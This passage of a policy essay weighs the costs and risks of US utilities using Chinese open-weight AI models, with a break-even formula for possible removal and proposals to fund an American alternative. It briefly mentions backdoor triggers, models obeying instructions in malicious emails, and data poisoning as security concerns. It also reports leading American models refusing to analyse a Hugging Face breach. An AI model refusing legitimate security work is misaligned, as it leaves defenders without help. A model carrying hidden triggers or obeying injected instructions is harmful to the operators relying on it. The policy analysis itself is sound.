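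*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes addressing the risk from Chinese models with the same mandatory safety tests as for any other model. Such tests can measure a weakness like obeying instructions in a malicious email. They are much less effective against a hidden trigger, so there is a reasonable case for combining tests for all models with a rule based on country of origin for a short list of dangerous functions.

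### What operators would give up

An operator limited to American open-weight models would have to use models about three months behind the best Chinese one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, estimates the gap using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

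The gap in months sounds much less serious than the House report's finding that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The gap is more useful to a utility deciding whether a model is good enough, because several models of nearly equal strength can fill the places between first and tenth.

A three-month gap would hardly matter for most infrastructure work, because a utility that spends half a year testing an agent before connecting it to a control system will always be using a fairly old model. The gap matters more to programmers and security teams, who often need the strongest model they can run themselves. When Hugging Face was broken into, it turned to GLM-5.2 because leading American models refused to analyse the attack. Raschka's estimate concerns general ability, so it doesn't show whether Ergo is harder to hijack than Kimi.

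Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts warning that the lawmakers' actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in that argument, but Coinbase did cut its AI spending by nearly half after moving routine work to Chinese models.

A utility's saving from using Chinese models depends mostly on how much it uses AI. Most of the spending on open models went to Chinese ones, so Menlo's average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones give a rough idea of the saving. A small utility that used two billion tokens a year to summarise logs (an invented figure) would pay $260 for the average open model and $1,400 for the average closed one. The difference of $1,140 is less than most consultants charge for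 a day. A large utility whose agents used a billion tokens a day would pay about $47,000 a year for open models and $256,000 for closed ones, a saving of roughly $208,000.

These averages mix strong and weak models, and a closed model may need fewer tokens or fewer attempts to finish a task. In CAISI's cost comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than its closest American equivalent on some tasks and more on others.

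A utility that runs its own model would probably save little by choosing a Chinese one. It pays for computers, electricity and staff, so an American model of similar size and design should cost about as much to run. If the American model were less capable, the utility might need a larger one or more human checking to get the same results.

### Paying now or removing later

The saving has to be weighed against the chance that the operator will later have to take the model out. Let *s* be the yearly saving from a Chinese model, *t* the number of years before a possible ban, *q* the chance that the ban comes, and *R* the cost of removal. Leaving aside the risk of sabotage, the Chinese model is the cheaper choice if

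*s* × *t* > *q* × *R*

The large utility that saves $208,000 a year would save $624,000 over three years. If there were a 25% chance of a ban and removal would cost $2 million (both figures are invented), the expected cost of removal would be $500,000, so the Chinese model would be slightly cheaper. The small utility would save only $3,420 over the same period. With the same chance of a ban, the Chinese model would save it money only if removal cost less than about $13,700. Retesting an agent connected to control equipment would almost certainly cost more than that.

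A small operator has little financial reason to take the risk of using a Chinese model. A large one may have a good reason, especially for jobs where it can switch models easily. At DoorDash, *R* was low for most of the Chinese models and higher for the one embedded in a larger system. Whatever its view of China, an operator can keep *R* down by writing software that works with more than one model and by keeping its test cases.

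The chairmen worry more about the cost to the country. According to IANS, they warned in their report against waiting five years and then needing "another costly rip and replace effort". Individual companies have little reason to consider this. If thousands of them each make a sensible choice to save money, the government may later face a large bill or strong resistance to a ban. An early ban, however, would definitely cost all of them money to avoid a removal that may never be necessary. The chairmen's function ban would limit this problem because it would apply where removal is slowest and leave companies free to save money elsewhere.

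Beijing's response could add to the cost. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry objects to American measures, and China can also restrict access to its models.

### Funding an American alternative

The House Select Committee on China looked into whether American companies must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If a good American open-weight model cost about the same to run as a Chinese one, *s* would fall almost to zero, and even a small chance of a ban would favour the American model. Companies would then have a reason to switch even if inspectors didn't require it. This is the strongest argument for the first aim in the House report, building an American alternative.

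Private companies have a weak incentive to provide such a model. Training it is expensive, but a utility that downloads the weights may never pay the developer anything. Chinese developers face the same problem, but state funds and subsidised computing help them bear the losses. American public money could help developers in a similar way.

The AI Action Plan says that companies seeking large-scale computing power often have to sign long-term contracts that start-ups and universities can't afford. It proposes that the government encourage a financial market in computing power, with spot and forward prices like those for other goods, so that a small developer could buy enough for one training run. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights. A safe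 harbor usually gives companies legal protection if they meet certain conditions.

A downloadable American model would also protect utilities against decisions by the US and Chinese governments. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents China's proposed export controls as its latest move to limit transfers of technology it considers vital to national security. The US government can cut off a hosted model, as it did in June, but neither government could delete an American model that a utility had already downloaded.

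There are serious objections to funding an American open-weight model. Anyone could download it, including criminals and the Chinese army, and nobody could recall it if it turned out to be dangerous. Models age quickly, so the government would have to pay for new versions for years. Amazon produced Ergo, so a subsidy might pay companies for work they would have done anyway. Building the model in America would not make it resistant to hijacking.

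The government could address some of these objections by attaching conditions to the money. It could require hijacking tests before release and pay only for models that do well. It could also require the developer to publish the training data and code, which most developers keep private. Outside researchers could then search the data for poisoned documents and, with enough computing power, repeat the training and compare the results. A utility can't get that kind of check on Qwen or most American models.
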